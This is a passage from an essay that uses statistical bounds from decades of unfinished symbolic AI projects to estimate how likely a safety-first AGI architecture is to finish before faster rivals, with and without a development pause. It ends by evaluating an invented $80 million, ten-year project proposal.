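An overrun ratio is the actual time divided by the planned time. If a project hasn't finished, its ratio can only be given as a minimum. In September 1990, Lenat and Guha thought Cyc might reach its goal in five more years. Thirty-six years have passed, so the ratio is at least 7. OpenCog's roadmap allowed about eleven years from 2011, and almost sixteen have passed, so its ratio is at least 1.4. Both figures rise every year and don't indicate what the final ratios will be. Soar and ACT-R have no ratio because they had no planned completion date.

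Statisticians call records of unfinished projects censored. Leaving them out makes projects look faster than they are. Four of the 37 students had still not handed in a thesis when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, and the average of 55.5 days excludes them. If two semesters are about 240 days, the average for all 37 was at least 75 days. The IT data have the same flaw, since they exclude projects that managers cancelled.

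### The highest chance of success that fits the record

A forecaster can still use the years in which nothing happened. The simplest model assumes that every project has the same chance, *p*, of producing an AGI in any given year. By 2026 ACT-R had run for 50 years, Soar for 44, Cyc for 42 and OpenCog for 18. That makes 154 project-years without an AGI. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 154 times, which gets smaller as *p* gets larger. It falls to 5 percent here:

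```
(1 - p)^154 = 0.05
          p = 0.019
```

If the yearly chance of success were higher than about 2 percent, a record this long would contain at least one success more than 95 percent of the time, so about 2 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. Surgeons use a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule that if a complication has never happened in *n* operations, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. For this record, 3/154 is 1.95 percent.

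If the yearly chance of completion is at the bound, the chance of completion within 20 years is 32 percent. This estimate depends on which projects count. Anderson built ACT-R to explain human thinking, so there is a good case for dropping it. A stricter forecaster might keep only Cyc and OpenCog, whose leaders set dates.

| Projects counted | Project-years | Upper bound per year | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
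|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 154 | 1.9% | 18% | 32% |
| Without ACT-R | 104 | 2.8% | 25% | 44% |
| Cyc and OpenCog | 60 | 4.9% | 39% | 63% |

These are the highest chances that fit the record reasonably well, and a best estimate would be lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point about medicine, where the bound is deliberately pessimistic because the event is a harm. Here the event is success, so the same bound is optimistic.

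A best estimate depends on what the forecaster thought likely before seeing the record. If every value of *p* from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely, the chance of success in the next 20 years is now 11 percent. Another standard neutral assumption, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 100 percent, gives 6 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that neutral assumptions can conflict in this way, and recommends using whatever else one knows about the subject.

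The record is strong evidence against confident forecasts of a short schedule. If each of the four projects had had an even chance of success in any ten years, the chance of 154 project-years without success would be about 1 in 43,000. Even for Cyc and OpenCog alone, it would be 1 in 64. Anyone who gives a new project of the same kind a 50 percent chance of success within a decade therefore has to explain what makes it different.

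But the record can't show that the approach will never work. If each project had a 1 percent chance of finishing each year, all four would still be unfinished about a fifth of the time. A chance of zero fits the record even better, but no number of years without a finished project could distinguish zero from a very small chance.

### How much the assumptions matter

The chance of success is surely not the same every year. A project can hardly finish in its first few years, so those years provide little evidence about its later chances. Leaving out the first ten years of each project raises the 20-year bound from 32 to 41 percent. A larger change may have come recently, if AI has made the work much cheaper. Only about eight project-years have passed since the start of 2025, and the bound from those alone is 31 percent per year. If the change is that large, the older record is almost irrelevant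 and the forecaster knows very little, but that is not a reason to accept a short schedule.

The projects were not independent either, since all four relied on explicit design. If they all failed for the same reason, four failures provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, the forecaster would count only the 50 years of the longest project, and the 20-year bound would be 70 percent.

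A broader reference class can also lower the bound. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that there have been roughly 300 cognitive architectures. Counting all of them, at an average of ten years each, gives 3,000 project-years and a 20-year bound of 2 percent. That is probably too low, because many were small or never aimed at AGI. Reasonable people could defend bounds from a few percent to 70 percent, depending mostly on what they count.

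The model also leaves out the extra work of proving that a system is safe. The 2 percent figure is convenient for further calculations, but it is not a measurement of safety-first work.

### Racing a faster method

A safety-first architecture is meant to be ready before someone builds an equally capable AI by a less safe method. Let *s* be the safe project's chance of finishing per year and *r* the rival's. In any short period, the two chances of finishing are in the ratio *s* to *r*, so the safe project finishes first with this probability:

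```
s / (s + r)
```

A forecast's *r* is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its median number of years. A median of 24 years gives 2.9 percent per year. With *s* at the bound of 1.95 percent, the safe project wins about 40 percent of the time. If the rival's median is five years, *r* is 13.9 percent and the safe project wins about 12 percent of the time.

Current forecasts cover more than this range, partly because they measure different things:

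- **Expert panel.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047.
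- **Online forecasters.** The forecasting site Metaculus gives a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system. To qualify, a system must meet several criteria. Mantic's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question, lists one of them as a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person.
- **AI Futures Project.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027.

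The table shows the safe project's chance of finishing first. The last column replaces the bound with 0.64 percent per year, which is the average value of *p* after 154 blank years if every value seemed equally likely at the start.

| Rival forecast | Median, counted from 2026 | Safe project at the bound | Safe project at 0.64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 24 years | 40% | 18% |
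| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 21 years | 37% | 16% |
| Metaculus | 4 years | 10% | 4% |
| Lifland and colleagues, better than top experts | About 1 year | 3% | 1% |

The expert panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Allowing for the other 20 percent would move the median to roughly 2057 and help the safe project a little. But there is a stronger reason to think these dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. For example, most of the same panel had expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reach three hours on a measure of how long a software task it can reliably complete, but it reached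 that level in April.

Todd's evidence mostly concerns mathematics, coding and company revenue. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the wider economy, which are closer to what the panel's definition requires. A weakness of the shortest forecast, by Lifland and colleagues, is that it relies heavily on one recent estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. Even so, the middle rows look more realistic for planning than the top one.

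AI improves the safe project's chance of finishing first only if it speeds up that project more than its rival. If it doubles both *s* and *r*, the chance stays the same. AI could help the safe project more, since it has become very good at writing proofs, but AI companies also use AI for their own research.

### What a pause would change

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development, and then want an international agreement. Their dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and the group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The length of a pause can therefore be added directly to their dates. The Forecasting Research Institute set no such condition, so some of its panelists may already have allowed for a slowdown.

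Suppose rivals stop completely for ten years while the safe project continues. It wins if it finishes during the pause, or if it finishes first afterwards:

```
1 - e^(-10s) + e^(-10s) * s/(s + r)
```

With a five-year rival and *s* at the bound, the pause raises the safe project's chance from 12 to 28 percent, with 18 points coming during the pause and 10 afterwards. A slowdown that only halves the rival's yearly chance raises the safe project's chance to 22 percent.

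These figures assume that rivals don't resume at a faster pace, but they might, because better chips could become available during the pause. They also assume that the pause doesn't apply to the safe project. Constructability needs a powerful coding model, so a ban on such models would slow it too. If a pause stops the safe project and its rivals equally, the odds don't change.

An agreement could instead last until a safe system is ready. Even with *s* at the bound, reaching an even chance of success would take 36 years. At 0.64 percent per year, it would take 108 years. Governments that want to wait for a safety-first architecture should therefore plan for several decades, unless a new project can show that it is faster than the old ones.

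### Judging a ten-year proposal

In an invented example, the founders of a project called Rowan ask for $80 million to employ 40 people from 2027 to the end of 2036. They plan to have AI write 20,000 small, readable modules and people review them, and they say the result will be "a transparent and provably safe general AI".

| What to look for | Rowan's first draft | A better version |
|---|---|---|
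| Fixed completion criterion | "Transparent and provably safe general AI" | Professional standard on 90% of 500 unseen office tasks, plus a computer-checked proof that the software can't change its own permissions |
| Early milestone that could fail | Finish the design document in 2028 | By the end of 2028, two main components together solve 50 of 100 new problems, and neither solves more than 20 alone |
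| Outside tests | Yearly demonstrations by staff | An outside body chooses the problems and publishes every result |
| Cost per unit, measured on a pilot | An estimate of 20 hours of review per module | The average for 200 modules picked at random |
| Funding that survives a missed date | $80 million, all spent by the end of 2036 | A further $19 million in reserve |
| Stated condition for stopping | None | Stop if the 2028 test fails and a repeat in 2030 fails too |

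The early milestone is the most useful to a forecaster, but only if a bad design would probably fail it. Suppose a funder gives Rowan's design a 10 percent chance of working. If a good design would pass the 2028 test 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent, passing raises that chance to 31 percent and failing cuts it to 3 percent. A finished design document is weaker evidence because almost any team can produce one. If 95 percent of good designs and 90 percent of bad ones reach that milestone, reaching it raises the chance only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

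The pilot tests the review budget of 20 hours per module. At that rate, 20,000 modules need 200 person-years of review, half of the 400 that Rowan has. If the pilot showed that reviewers needed 50 hours, because they had to recheck old modules whenever a new one affected them, review alone would take 500 person-years and the schedule would be impossible. It would be encouraging if the second hundred modules went faster than the first, but Rowan should assume only the improvement it has measured, since Lenat's 1985 plan also counted on the work getting easier. Rowan also needs to check that adding modules raises its score on the outside tests, because nobody knows whether 20,000 will be enough.

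The reserve would pay for 2.4 more years at the planned rate, which is enough to cover the 24 percent delay of a typical public-sector IT project but not one of the extreme cases. Without a reserve, a team that is a year late may have to take on customers who want something else, as Cycorp did.

A reserve can also prolong a hopeless project, so the funder should write the stopping condition before work begins and let the outside body decide whether Rowan has met it. A year's delay on the modules is a reason to use the reserve, but the project should probably stop if it fails the joint test twice, even if there is money left. The funder might also require a review if AI companies develop the same components first.

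Rowan's founders say they have a 70 percent chance of finishing by the end of 2036. The four older projects support at most 18 percent on the simple model, or 39 percent if only Cyc and OpenCog count. The improved proposal doesn't justify 70 percent either, because nobody has run the tests yet. But even a funder who doesn't believe the date could reasonably spend $16 million on the first two years to find out whether the components work together.
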